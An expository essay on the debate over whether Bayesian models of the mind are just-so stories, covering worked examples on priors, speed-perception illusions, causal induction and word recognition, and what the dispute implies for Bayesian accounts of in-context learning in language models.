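# Critiques of Bayesian models of the mind and their lessons for Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

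## Bayes' rule, levels of explanation and in-context learning

Bayesian models of cognition explain parts of human perception, learning and reasoning as inference under uncertainty. The modeller takes a problem that people face, such as working out what a new word means from a few uses of it, derives the best possible solution from probability theory, and compares that solution with what people do. If the two agree closely, the model's explanation is that people act that way because it is roughly the right way to solve the problem. The approach spread through cognitive science in the 2000s. Since about 2010 it has had persistent critics, including Matt Jones and Bradley Love and, separately, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis. They question how much such models explain, and whether a skilled modeller could fit one to almost any behaviour.

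Researchers have since given the same sort of explanation for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can learn a task from a few examples in their input. This ability is called in-context learning, and several research groups describe it as approximate Bayesian inference. The old dispute therefore has a new test case, and researchers can examine its training data, objective and internal workings far more directly than those of a human mind.

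### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a basic result of probability theory. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. It is the same for every hypothesis under comparison and only scales the posteriors so that they add up to one, which is why textbooks often shorten the rule to "posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood".

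Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, a hypothesis that scores low on one must score very high on the other to be the most probable. The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. Sunshine has the highest prior, but grey clouds are unusual on a sunny day. A nearby forest fire would explain the view about as well as rain would, but fires are rare. Rain has the highest posterior probability because it is common enough and fits the view well.

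Numbers make the role of the prior plainer. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, take a 30-year-old man who has just tested positive for lung cancer. In their example the prior probability that such a man has the disease is 0.005. The blood test comes out positive for 0.995 of people with cancer (its hit rate) and for 0.01 of people without it (its false-alarm rate). A positive result can arise in either way, so P(E) is the sum of the two:

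P(cancer | positive) = (0.005 × 0.995) / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 200,000 such men, 1,000 have cancer, and 995 of those test positive. Of the 199,000 without cancer, 1,990 also test positive. Two out of three positive results are therefore false alarms, even though the test rarely misses a case.

Now suppose the patient is a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior of 1 in 3. The same positive result gives a posterior of about 0.98. Most people, including doctors, find the effect of the prior counterintuitive. Bowers and Davis cite a 1982 report that 95 out of 100 doctors put the posterior close to the hit rate, as if the prior did not matter. Two people who agree about the evidence and the rule can still reach posteriors of 0.33 and 0.98 because their priors differ, which is why arguments about Bayesian models of the mind are often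 about the prior.

A learner often needs to predict the next observation more than to judge which hypothesis is true. The Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, with both values equally likely at the start. Before any toss, the forecast for heads is 0.5. One head raises the posterior probability of the 0.8 hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, so the new forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

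A prior on which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely would give almost the same forecast at this point, 0.67. After ten heads in a row, this second forecast would reach 0.92, but the first could not exceed 0.8 because its prior includes no bias above that.

To choose an action, Bayesian decision theory combines a posterior or forecast with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. The best action is the one with the highest expected value. Suppose that treatment does four times as much good to a patient with cancer as it does harm to a patient without it. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above one in five, so the 30-year-old with the positive test should have it. Another of Bowers and Davis's patients, who has a cough and a 0.02 probability of cancer, should not. If the harm were as large as the good, the threshold would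 be one in two, and the first man should also go untreated, even though his probability of cancer is the same as before. A psychologist who observes only people's choices therefore has to make assumptions about what they value. As Bowers and Davis point out, both the ingredients and the shape of a person's utility function tend to be unknown.

### Levels of explanation

A model of this kind describes an ideal solution, but doesn't establish how that solution relates to what happens in the brain. Both sides of the dispute discuss that relation in terms that come from the study of vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Aerodynamics explains why feathers have the structure they have and why birds' wings differ in shape. Marr thought that much of neuroscience had been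 collecting facts about neurons without a theory of the problem that vision solves.

David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining any information-processing system. In his example of bird flight, aerodynamics belongs to the top level and feathers to the bottom one. His other example, a supermarket cash register, illustrates all three.

The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why its solution is appropriate. A cash register adds. It should add rather than multiply because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Those conditions are enough to define addition. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses. A register might use decimal numerals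 and add from the right, carrying a digit where necessary, or it might work in binary. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as wires and transistors in the register or nerve cells in a child who adds in the same way.

Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, because many algorithms can solve the same problem and many devices can run the same algorithm. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for judging depth from the two eyes' images. Experiments on human vision counted against the first and supported the second, but Marr and Poggio's account of the problem stayed the same. The experiments were informative because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when a task becomes very hard or important information is missing. Good performance under ordinary conditions is much weaker evidence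 of which algorithm is in use.

Bowers and Davis note that most Bayesian models of the mind belong to the computational level. They describe a goal and the logic of reaching it, without specifying the mental representations and processes involved.

### Rational analysis

Marr worked on vision. The psychologist John Anderson carried the idea over to memory, categorisation and other forms of higher cognition, under the name of rational analysis. His starting assumption was that the cognitive system adapts a person's behaviour to the environment as well as possible. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, declined to derive this from evolution, which in many cases does not optimise. He treated it as a hypothesis that stands or falls with the predictions it yields. The method has six steps, and Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis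 of cognition*, work through them for human memory:

1. Specify the goals of the system. Memory should make each item available in proportion to the chance that the person will need it.
2. Model the environment. The chance of needing an item depends on its history of use. A reader who met a fact about Iraq one sentence ago may well need it in the next sentence, and a reader who met it several days ago probably will not.
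3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits. Here the only assumption is that people search their memories one at a time, at a fixed cost C for each.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour. If p is the chance that a person needs an item and G is the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop when pG falls below C.
5. Compare the prediction with the evidence. In Anderson's model the chance of recall drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly, as a power function of the time since the last use. Human forgetting follows a similar curve.
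6. If the predictions are off, revise the theory and go round again.

On this account, people forget old items because they are unlikely to need them, so forgetting is not a defect. The explanation lies mostly in the environment rather than in the mind. Chater and Oaksford call such explanations purposive (another common word is teleological) and compare them with the statement that the heart's function is to pump blood.

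The second step is delicate. Anderson wrote that to measure how often people need a given fact, a researcher would have to follow them around and record every fact they used. He relied instead on a model of library loans, in which a book's past borrowings predict its future ones, and proposed that the same relation holds for memory. This proxy is sensible, but it is still a choice, and the sixth step lets a researcher change it after seeing the results. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on rational analysis lists this among the standing objections, since a theorist who makes up the environment to fit the data has produced a just-so story, an explanation that could have been adjusted to fit the opposite result.

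### In-context learning

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The weights normally stay fixed when someone uses the trained model. The user supplies a prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time.

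In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that it could carry out many tasks after a handful of demonstrations in the prompt. They called this in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a short example, a prompt that asks the model to fill in the dots:

the sea – la mer, oysters – huître, the window – la fenêtre, cheese – ...

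The answer is *fromage*. Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. The pairs also provide evidence about the task's details. The first pair alone would fit a rule that every answer needs an article, but the second counts against that rule. In general, such a prompt consists of n input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), followed by a new input for which the model has to produce the output.

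Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 such pairs. In one of their tests, GPT-3 had to remove stray symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply for large models than for small ones. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights through further training on thousands of examples of one task. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the network retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

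In-context learning is puzzling because GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, not to learn from lists of examples, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

### One form of explanation for minds and models

The Bayesian account of in-context learning leans towards treating it as recognition. It assumes that each stretch of training text reflects an unobserved topic or rule, called a latent task, and that the model infers which task the prompt reflects. The possible tasks are the hypotheses, the examples in the prompt are the data, and the model's next-token probabilities are the posterior predictive distribution.

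Some of the people who study language models in this way previously worked on Bayesian models of the mind. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explicitly adopt rational analysis. They explain how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, behave on simple artificial tasks by asking what an ideal learner with limited resources would do. One of them, Noah Goodman, had earlier modelled human category learning as Bayesian inference. Thomas Griffiths, a leading proponent of Bayesian models of the mind, now applies Marr's levels to both people and neural networks, as in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that the line between Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation is blurred in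 neural networks.

Bayesian theorists in both fields claim that a system behaves as it does because it approximates ideal inference, so the older dispute about minds is relevant to language models. A theorist can choose a prior to fit a network's behaviour as easily as a person's. In either case, a simpler rule may produce the same outputs, and a close match with ideal inference may reveal little about the system's internal steps.

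Researchers can check a Bayesian account more thoroughly when they know the prior. Feder and Urbanke generated their own coins, so they knew the prior before training began. They trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on the same sequences from the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer did better by 2.293 bits, a unit that reflects how much probability a forecaster gave to what came next. The two corresponding ideal forecasters differed by 2.290 bits. No psychologist has this control over everything a person has experienced, and nobody has it over a model like GPT-3, whose training text came largely from the web rather than from a prior specified beforehand.

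## The case for Bayesian models of the mind

Bowers and Davis understood Bayesian modellers to be claiming that evolution has given people brains that exploit the statistics of their environment almost perfectly. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that hardly any modellers believe this. The paper defends the approach by explaining what optimal solutions are useful for and by pointing to results that it credits to the approach.

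### Optimal solutions as a tool

On their account, a modeller explains behaviour by working out the best solution to a problem. Which solution is best depends on the problem, so the modeller has to specify what people know beforehand, what they observe and what they are trying to achieve. The best solution then follows mathematically. The empirical claims of a Bayesian model are therefore claims about the problem people are solving.

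Griffiths and colleagues also deny that people compute the optimal solution. Humans have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, so exact inference from any possible pattern of receptor activity would take far too long. The same is true of recognising objects or interpreting sentences. When people closely match the ideal solution, Griffiths and colleagues see a reason to look for a feasible approximation to it.

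In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis likened this position to what they had called methodological Bayesianism. A methodological Bayesian uses Bayesian models as benchmarks without claiming that the mind computes that way, whereas a theoretical Bayesian claims that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. Griffiths and colleagues think the methodological view is dominant, but they admit that anyone who finds that behaviour agrees with Bayesian inference must suppose that the mind approximates it somehow, which blurs the distinction. A few studies, such as a 2006 experiment on everyday predictions, argue that people are close to optimal at a particular task, and the defenders accept that such studies need strong constraints on their assumptions.

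### What a function adds to a mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what a teleological explanation, one that appeals to function, adds to an account of mechanisms. In it, cognitive scientists have identified every mental and neural process behind human behaviour, but they still have to work out why people have these processes rather than others, whether a simple theory unifies them, and whether a computer could behave similarly by other means.

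In practice nobody has such a list, and the defenders make the stronger claim that psychologists need an idea of what a mental process is for before they can make sense of its parts. By analogy, they find it inconceivable that anyone could work out how a pocket calculator functions without any idea that it does arithmetic.

The calculator is a favourable example, because engineers designed it to do arithmetic. Nobody wrote a specification for memory or vision, so a psychologist has to propose what problem each one solves, and may infer that problem from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. A mechanism can also match a function without existing because of it. Griffiths and colleagues say only that the match "may be why people act the way that they do". They treat the function as a reason why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another, as biologists do, but a good fit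 to present behaviour cannot show that selection did so.

### Shepard's law of generalisation

The oldest result on the defenders' list is a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 for intelligent organisms anywhere in the universe. Under this law, an organism's readiness to extend what it has learned about one thing to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two.

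Shepard and Kannappan (1990) summarise the reasoning in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. A learner assumes that the first example belongs to some region of similar things that share its important property, but does not know the region's location, size or shape. For example, a doctor might have seen one healthy patient with a hormone level of 60. The healthy range is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 units wide and could lie anywhere that includes 60. A range of width s that contains 60 also contains a level d units away with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. Averaging over the three widths gives a probability of 0.39 that a level of 70 is healthy, 0.11 for 80 and zero for 90. The probability falls steeply at first and then more slowly, although no single hypothesis has that shape.

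With a continuous spread of possible widths, the same average can be exactly exponential. If the probability density of a width s is s·e^(−s/b)/b², where b sets the typical scale, the chance that the region extends to distance d is

∫ (1 − d/s) · (s·e^(−s/b)/b²) ds = e^(−d/b),

with the integral running over all widths greater than d. Other assumptions about width give similar curves, which is why Shepard expected the law to hold so widely.

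To test the law, researchers need to measure psychological distance, which Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, caution can only be inferred indirectly. Shepard used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the more similar two items are, the closer together they lie. This method assumes that similarity falls with distance but doesn't assume a particular curve, so finding an exponential one is still informative. Shepard found exponential curves in humans for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, and in pigeons for colours. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* adds evidence from honeybees that had learned where a reward lay in relation to a landmark.

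Most of this evidence came from small sets of artificial stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They combined 214,200 existing similarity ratings with 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people, who were asked, for example, how likely one animal was to have an enzyme found in another. An exponential curve correlated with the data at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise in the ratings. It fit the similarity ratings better than a straight line did in all three categories. A quadratic curve and a more flexible one largely overlapped with it, so the general shape is better supported than the exact formula.

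A good fit does not show that Shepard's reasoning is the right explanation. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, derives the exponential without any theory of inference. Frank argues that moving the zero point of any reasonable scale of perception should leave the pattern unchanged (shift invariance). A given extra distance then always reduces generalisation by the same proportion, and only an exponential does that. If this is right, the curves in people, pigeons and bees fit both accounts equally well. But the Bayesian account makes further predictions. If the doctor's examples are random draws from the healthy range, the doctor should be less willing to call 70 healthy after seeing four healthy patients with levels between 52 and 60 than after seeing only two, at 52 and 60.

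### Drift towards the prior

In the 1930s Frederic Bartlett showed someone an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl and asked them to draw it from memory. Each person after that saw only the previous person's drawing and did the same. Along the chain the owl turned into a cat. Bartlett concluded that people's cultural expectations shape what they remember and that the distortions add up. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) derived a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule and tested it with pictures of fish.

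Someone who has glimpsed a fish has a noisy impression of its width. If they also know roughly how wide fish are, their best estimate is a compromise:

estimate = λ × observed width + (1 − λ) × prior mean, where λ = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

When the noise and the prior have the same variance, the estimate is halfway between the observation and the prior mean. If the noise variance falls to a quarter of the prior variance, λ rises to 0.8 and the estimate stays closer to the observation. This bias makes memory more accurate on average. In a chain, however, each person applies it to an already biased estimate, so the average drifts towards the prior mean whatever the starting width. More generally, if everyone shares a prior and remembers a random draw from their posterior, the chain eventually produces each item about as often as the prior implies.

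Xu and Griffiths trained two groups of students on farmed fish with a mean width of either 3.66 or 4.72 cm. Eighteen students in each group then formed chains. The first students in both groups saw the same 120 widths and produced averages of 4.22 and 4.21 cm. The last students produced averages of 3.20 and 3.68 cm. On average, each reconstruction moved about a third of the way to the chain's resting point. The groups moved apart in the predicted direction, but by less than half the difference between their training means, and both ended below those means.

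To find out why, Xu and Griffiths ran chains with untrained students, which settled at 3.54 cm. They suggested that the trained students had combined their training with a general expectation that fish are narrower. That could explain the group trained on 4.72 cm, but not the group trained on 3.66 cm, whose chains settled at 3.20 cm, below both 3.54 and 3.66. A second experiment, in which each student formed their own chains, gave 3.32 cm for the same training mean, and a later one with two colours of fish gave 3.10 cm. Another possible explanation is that students tended to make the fish slightly too narrow. If each person closes a third of the gap to the training mean, undershooting by 0.1 cm every time would lower the width at which the chain settles by about 0.3 cm.

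Bowers and Davis object that Bayes' rule isn't needed to predict that memory leans towards what people already know. Griffiths and colleagues answer that the Bayesian model specifies exactly how people should use their prior knowledge, which makes the bias principled rather than arbitrary. This does add to the prediction, but the fish experiments did not vary the noise, so they tested the direction of the drift more than the formula for its size. The defenders also value the prediction because it applies to learning as well as memory. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had chains of people learn a relation between two quantities, each person from the previous person's answers. Relations that are easy to learn became more common as the chains went on.

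The compromise between observation and expectation also appears in speech perception. Listeners find it harder to tell two vowels apart when both are close to a typical vowel of their language, which psychologists call the perceptual magnet effect. *The influence of categories on perception* (Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan, 2009) explains this effect as the best response to noise. A listener who knows the vowel categories should shift an unclear sound towards the average of the category it probably belongs to. This makes sounds near that average seem more alike, and sounds on either side of a category boundary seem more different because they shift towards different averages.

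Earlier theories had already reproduced the effect, and Bowers and Davis object that the Bayesian analysis fits many different mechanisms. Griffiths and colleagues see this as a strength. They argue that the earlier theories succeeded because they all approximated the optimal solution, and that the analysis identifies what they had in common. The analysis therefore explains why a class of mechanisms succeeds, but it cannot help a psychologist choose between them.

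### Whether a cause exists

The work on causal judgment is arguably the clearest case of Bayesian modeling changing a research question. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) considers how people judge whether one thing causes another. Suppose that 30 of 60 untreated mice express a gene, compared with 36 of 60 mice injected with a chemical. For a different gene and chemical, the numbers are 54 of 60 and 60 of 60. One established measure, ΔP, subtracts the untreated proportion from the treated one and gives 0.1 in both cases. The main alternative, Patricia Cheng's causal power, divides ΔP by the proportion of untreated mice that do not express the gene, because the chemical can make a difference only in mice that would not otherwise express it. Causal power is 0.2 for the first chemical and 1 for the second.

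Each measure fitted some experiments and failed on others. When an effect is equally common with and without the supposed cause, for example, both give zero. People's ratings in such cases nevertheless rise with how common the effect is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum pointed out that ΔP and causal power both estimate how strong a cause is, on the assumption that it exists. People may be judging whether it exists at all. The new model, causal support, compares the two possibilities:

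support = log [ P(data | there is a causal link) / P(data | there is no link) ]

Each probability is an average over all possible strengths of the chemical and of the background causes, with every strength equally likely beforehand.

Support can vary between experiments in which ΔP, one of the older measures, is zero. If none of eight treated and none of eight untreated mice express the gene, the data are nine times as probable without a link as with one. If all sixteen express it, the evidence is nearly neutral, at 1.4 to 1 in favour of a link, because the chemical could not have raised a rate that was already at its maximum. Support is therefore higher when the effect is common, and so are people's ratings. Support also depends on sample size, so with 80 mice in each group and no gene expression, the data would be 81 times as probable without a link.

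The model could also explain a result that other researchers had set aside. Lober and Shanks had compared cases with the same ΔP and found that ratings dipped at an intermediate base rate. They wrote that the effect "probably should not be given undue weight" because it was not linear. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that neither ΔP nor causal power can produce such a dip, whereas causal support predicts effects of this kind.

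Causal support did not fully hold up in later experiments by Mimi Liljeholm, in which people paid less attention to sample size than it implies and more to causal power and the base rate. Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, responded with another Bayesian model, whose prior favours causes that are few and strong. This model accounted for judgments of both whether a cause exists and how strong it is. Defenders hold that particular Bayesian models can fail even though the framework as a whole cannot, and this episode supports them. It also shows that the prior is the easiest part of a model to repair, since Lu and colleagues changed it and kept Cheng's rule for how causes combine.

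### The argument from coherence

The defenders' most general argument is that beliefs should fit together as the laws of probability require, because beliefs that don't can commit a person to a certain loss. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5, which add up to more than 1. They should be willing to pay 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and they will lose 20 pence whatever the weather.

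Griffiths and colleagues argue that the mind needs this kind of consistency because it builds models of the world rather than just answering isolated questions. When people judge the depth of a tabletop, for example, they take account of the wall, the light, their own position and the manuscript covering part of it. A collection of separate tricks could easily produce contradictions. One trick might imply that Berlin is larger than Hamburg because it is a capital, while another might imply that capitals tend to be smaller than other cities. If the mind builds coherent models, they say, a Bayesian analysis is "close to inevitable".

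This argument holds only if people's beliefs are coherent, and they may not be. Griffiths and colleagues themselves claim only that human knowledge is coherent "at least locally and partially". The doctors who ignored how rare a disease was when they interpreted a positive test were not reasoning coherently. Defenders of Bayesian models also can't rely on the coherence of exact Bayesian inference, because they accept that it is infeasible for most realistic problems, and approximations to it can be incoherent. They count non-Bayesian procedures that reconcile conflicting constraints as approximations to Bayesian methods. That may be fair, but then finding some coherence in people's beliefs is only weak evidence for Bayesian models over those procedures.

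### Bayesian models and large neural networks

Since these exchanges, the largest advances in artificial intelligence have come from neural networks rather than better Bayesian methods, which might suggest that Bayes' rule matters less to intelligence than its supporters thought. By 2024 Griffiths and other defenders were arguing that the two approaches are complementary. In Marr's terms, a Bayesian model describes the computational level, while a neural network is a hypothesis about the algorithm or its implementation. Both can be correct if the network's behaviour comes close enough to the Bayesian solution.

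They offer several reasons to expect that it can. The usual training objectives reward a network for giving high probability to the data, and the common practice of shrinking its weights slightly at each step acts like a prior in favour of small weights. Thomas McCoy and Griffiths also showed how to transfer a chosen prior into a network. They drew many artificial languages from a Bayesian model's prior and trained a network to learn such languages quickly. The network could then learn a new language from as little data as a Bayesian model that uses explicit grammars, although the network had no grammar built in. This answers the objection that networks cannot have the structured expectations found in Bayesian models, but it leaves open whether ordinary training, or human experience, would instil the same expectations.

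Defenders now also recommend Bayesian models for studying the networks themselves, which are often as hard to inspect as people. McCoy, Griffiths and others reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. They found this effect in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When counting letters, GPT-4 was right more often if the answer was 30 than if it was 29, and 30 appears over four times as often in natural text.

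This prediction could have failed, but the broader defence is harder to test. If a network matches no Bayesian model with any prior, Griffiths and the other defenders still regard the Bayesian ideal as a useful starting point and suggest explaining systematic departures from it as approximate inference with limited resources. Unless researchers measure those limits independently, they can count both a match and a mismatch as support for the theory.

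## The charge that priors are fitted to the data

Griffiths and the other defenders hold that a Bayesian model's empirical claims are its assumptions about the problem people are solving. A modeller has to choose a prior, a likelihood, the set of hypotheses under consideration, and often a utility function. Bowers and Davis argue that in many published models, the modeller made these choices after seeing how people behave. A close match between model and behaviour then shows only that some set of assumptions makes the behaviour optimal. If people had behaved differently, another set would have supported the same conclusion, which is why Bowers and Davis call such models just-so stories.

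Bowers and Davis set a strict standard for claiming that behaviour is close to optimal. The modeller should derive the assumptions from the task, the environment and perhaps independent facts about biology or the limits of memory, without regard to the data the model is meant to explain. They find that models of speed perception, reading, reasoning and football penalties fall short of this standard. The charge is much more convincing in some of these cases than in others.

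### A prior for slow motion

Objects seem to move more slowly when they have little contrast with their background, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains the illusion by assuming that visual measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, so the best estimate of the speed is closer to the slow speeds the observer expects.

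The calculation uses the same weighted average as in the fish experiments. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and the observer measures a speed of 10.

High contrast, measurement variance 25: estimate = 10 × 100 / (100 + 25) = 8

Low contrast, measurement variance 100: estimate = 10 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 5

The measured speed is the same in both cases, but the low-contrast object appears to move at 5 rather than 8. This result depends on the prior, and Weiss and colleagues admitted they had "no direct evidence" for it. Bowers and Davis also doubt that the prior is optimal. An ideal observer might expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind, but this model uses one prior for everything.

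But the model is less flexible than this suggests. Its only free parameter is the ratio of the two variances. No value of that ratio could make an object appear faster at low contrast, because the estimate always lies between zero and the measured speed.

Weiss and colleagues also applied the model to illusions of direction. At low contrast, a thin rhombus that moves horizontally appears to move diagonally, while a fat one still appears to move horizontally. An edge gives no information about motion along its own length. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they leave its motion uncertain, and the prior favours a slower, diagonal motion that fits the measurements fairly well. Weiss and colleagues varied the free parameter over two orders of magnitude, and the prediction kept the same form. No setting could make the model predict more accurate judgments for thin rhombuses than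 for fat ones. The same prior also accounted for several illusions with overlapping gratings, so it was more than a patch for one effect, although the researchers adjusted the parameter by hand for each experiment.

To fit the speed data more closely, Weiss and colleagues added a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis also object to this function, saying that only the better fit justified it. The objection is partly fair, because Weiss and colleagues found one such function by a numerical search. But they also cite a study in which Hürlimann, Kiper and Carandini measured the function for each observer in a separate task and found that the model's predictions then broadly agreed with the data. That separate measurement is the kind of independent constraint that Bowers and Davis ask for.

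More seriously, Peter Thompson reported in 1982 that the illusion reverses at high speeds. When more than about eight stripes of a grating pass a point each second (8 Hz), low-contrast gratings appear faster. Weiss and colleagues discounted this result because Thompson had later failed to reproduce it with a different method and had come to think it was probably an artefact. But Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005), in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, then confirmed that fast stimuli can appear faster than they really are when contrast is low, an effect that a prior centred on zero cannot produce.

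A prior of another shape can. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, inferred the prior from behaviour instead of assuming its form. Five observers judged which of two gratings was moving faster, in 72 combinations of speed and contrast. When the prior changes smoothly, their model implies approximately that

perceived speed = true speed + (slope of the log prior) × (noise variance)

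With a slope of −0.04, a noise variance of 25 lowers the perceived speed by 1 and a variance of 100 lowers it by 4. A slope of +0.04 raises it by the same amounts. Stocker and Simoncelli noted that their model could therefore fit a reversal at high speeds with a prior that rises there.

Stocker and Simoncelli's remark was hypothetical. None of the five observers showed a reversal at speeds up to 12 degrees of visual angle per second, and Stocker and Simoncelli did not fit a rising prior to anyone. Bowers and Davis, however, describe the remark as a response to the contrary findings and object that only the data motivate the new prior. The remark does support their point about flexibility, because if the slope of the prior can change sign from one speed to another, the model can fit an illusion in either direction.

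It cannot fit every combination of results, though. A drop of 1 in perceived speed could come from a slope of −0.04 and a variance of 25, or from a slope of −0.02 and a variance of 50. Stocker and Simoncelli could tell these possibilities apart because noise also makes an observer's answers less consistent from trial to trial. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* reports more generally that, under broad conditions, behaviour is in principle enough to recover the parts of such a model.

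Recovering a prior from behaviour doesn't show that it matches the environment. Stocker and Simoncelli thought measuring the speeds people encounter would be difficult, because movements of the body, head and eyes shift the image on the retina. *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion* confirms that how people walk and where they look significantly affect the pattern of motion they see.

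The link between contrast and noise allows a further test of the model. In the formula, contrast can affect perceived speed only by changing the noise. If people discriminate speeds equally well at high and low contrast, there should be no illusion, whatever the prior. Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed in the human visual system*, tested five people with high- and low-contrast gratings. On a bright display, low-contrast gratings appeared slower at 2 to 8 Hz and faster at 16 Hz, but contrast had no significant effect on how well they could tell speeds apart.

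With so few people, this does not establish that the noise was equal, and Stocker and Simoncelli had found more noise at low contrast. But in another experiment, reported in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) found that the precision of people's comparisons depended on the contrast of one of the two gratings but not the other. They suggest that contrast may directly change the visual system's response to speed rather than make it noisier.

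A rising prior also doesn't easily explain why the two sets of observers differed. Hassan and Hammett's gratings had two cycles per degree, so 16 Hz corresponds to 8 degrees per second, a speed that Stocker and Simoncelli had tested without finding a reversal. A prior over speed alone would have to rise at that speed for one group but not the other. Stocker and Simoncelli say that the prior may depend on the details of the stimulus, which could explain the difference but gives the modeller another free choice. The slow prior remains a simple explanation of several illusions at low speeds, but the rising prior would be a just-so story without independent evidence.

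### Word frequency and letter order

The next case concerns word recognition. Dennis Norris, who helped write the defence of Bayesian models, had developed the Bayesian Reader, which treats recognising a printed word as an optimal decision based on noisy evidence. Colin Davis, one of the critics, had developed a non-Bayesian model of the same task.

People recognise common words faster than rare ones. In the Bayesian Reader, a word's prior probability is its frequency in the language, so a rare word needs more evidence. Suppose a reader wants odds of 100 to 1 before settling on a word, and each glimpse multiplies the odds in its favour by ten. A word with a prior of 1 in 10,000 then needs six glimpses, one with a prior of 1 in 100,000 needs seven, and one with a prior of 1 in a million needs eight. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds the same amount of time, so recognition time depends on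 the logarithm of frequency.

Griffiths and colleagues use this result to make the same charge against non-Bayesian models. Those models, including Davis's, give word frequency a logarithmic effect because a logarithm fits the data, whereas the effect follows from the theory in the Bayesian Reader. This part of the Bayesian Reader meets Bowers and Davis's standard, because researchers can count words in texts without measuring anyone's reading times.

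The rest of the model is more vulnerable. The age at which people learned a word also affects how quickly they recognise it, and Norris suggested that such factors could influence the reader's estimate of the word's prior probability. The model treats priming similarly. If people see the word *table* for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it, they then recognise TABLE more quickly, and the explanation is that the flash temporarily raised the word's prior. This might be sensible, since a word that has just appeared may well appear again. But unless the size of the increase comes from measurements of how often words recur, the prior can be adjusted to accommodate any influence that speeds up reading.

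The likelihood, which depends on how the reader represents letter order, changed too. The original scheme could not explain why *talbe* also primes TABLE. A later version explained this with a scheme borrowed from another model. Norris and colleagues then favoured a third scheme, which would help explain how people recognise CAT inside TREECAT.

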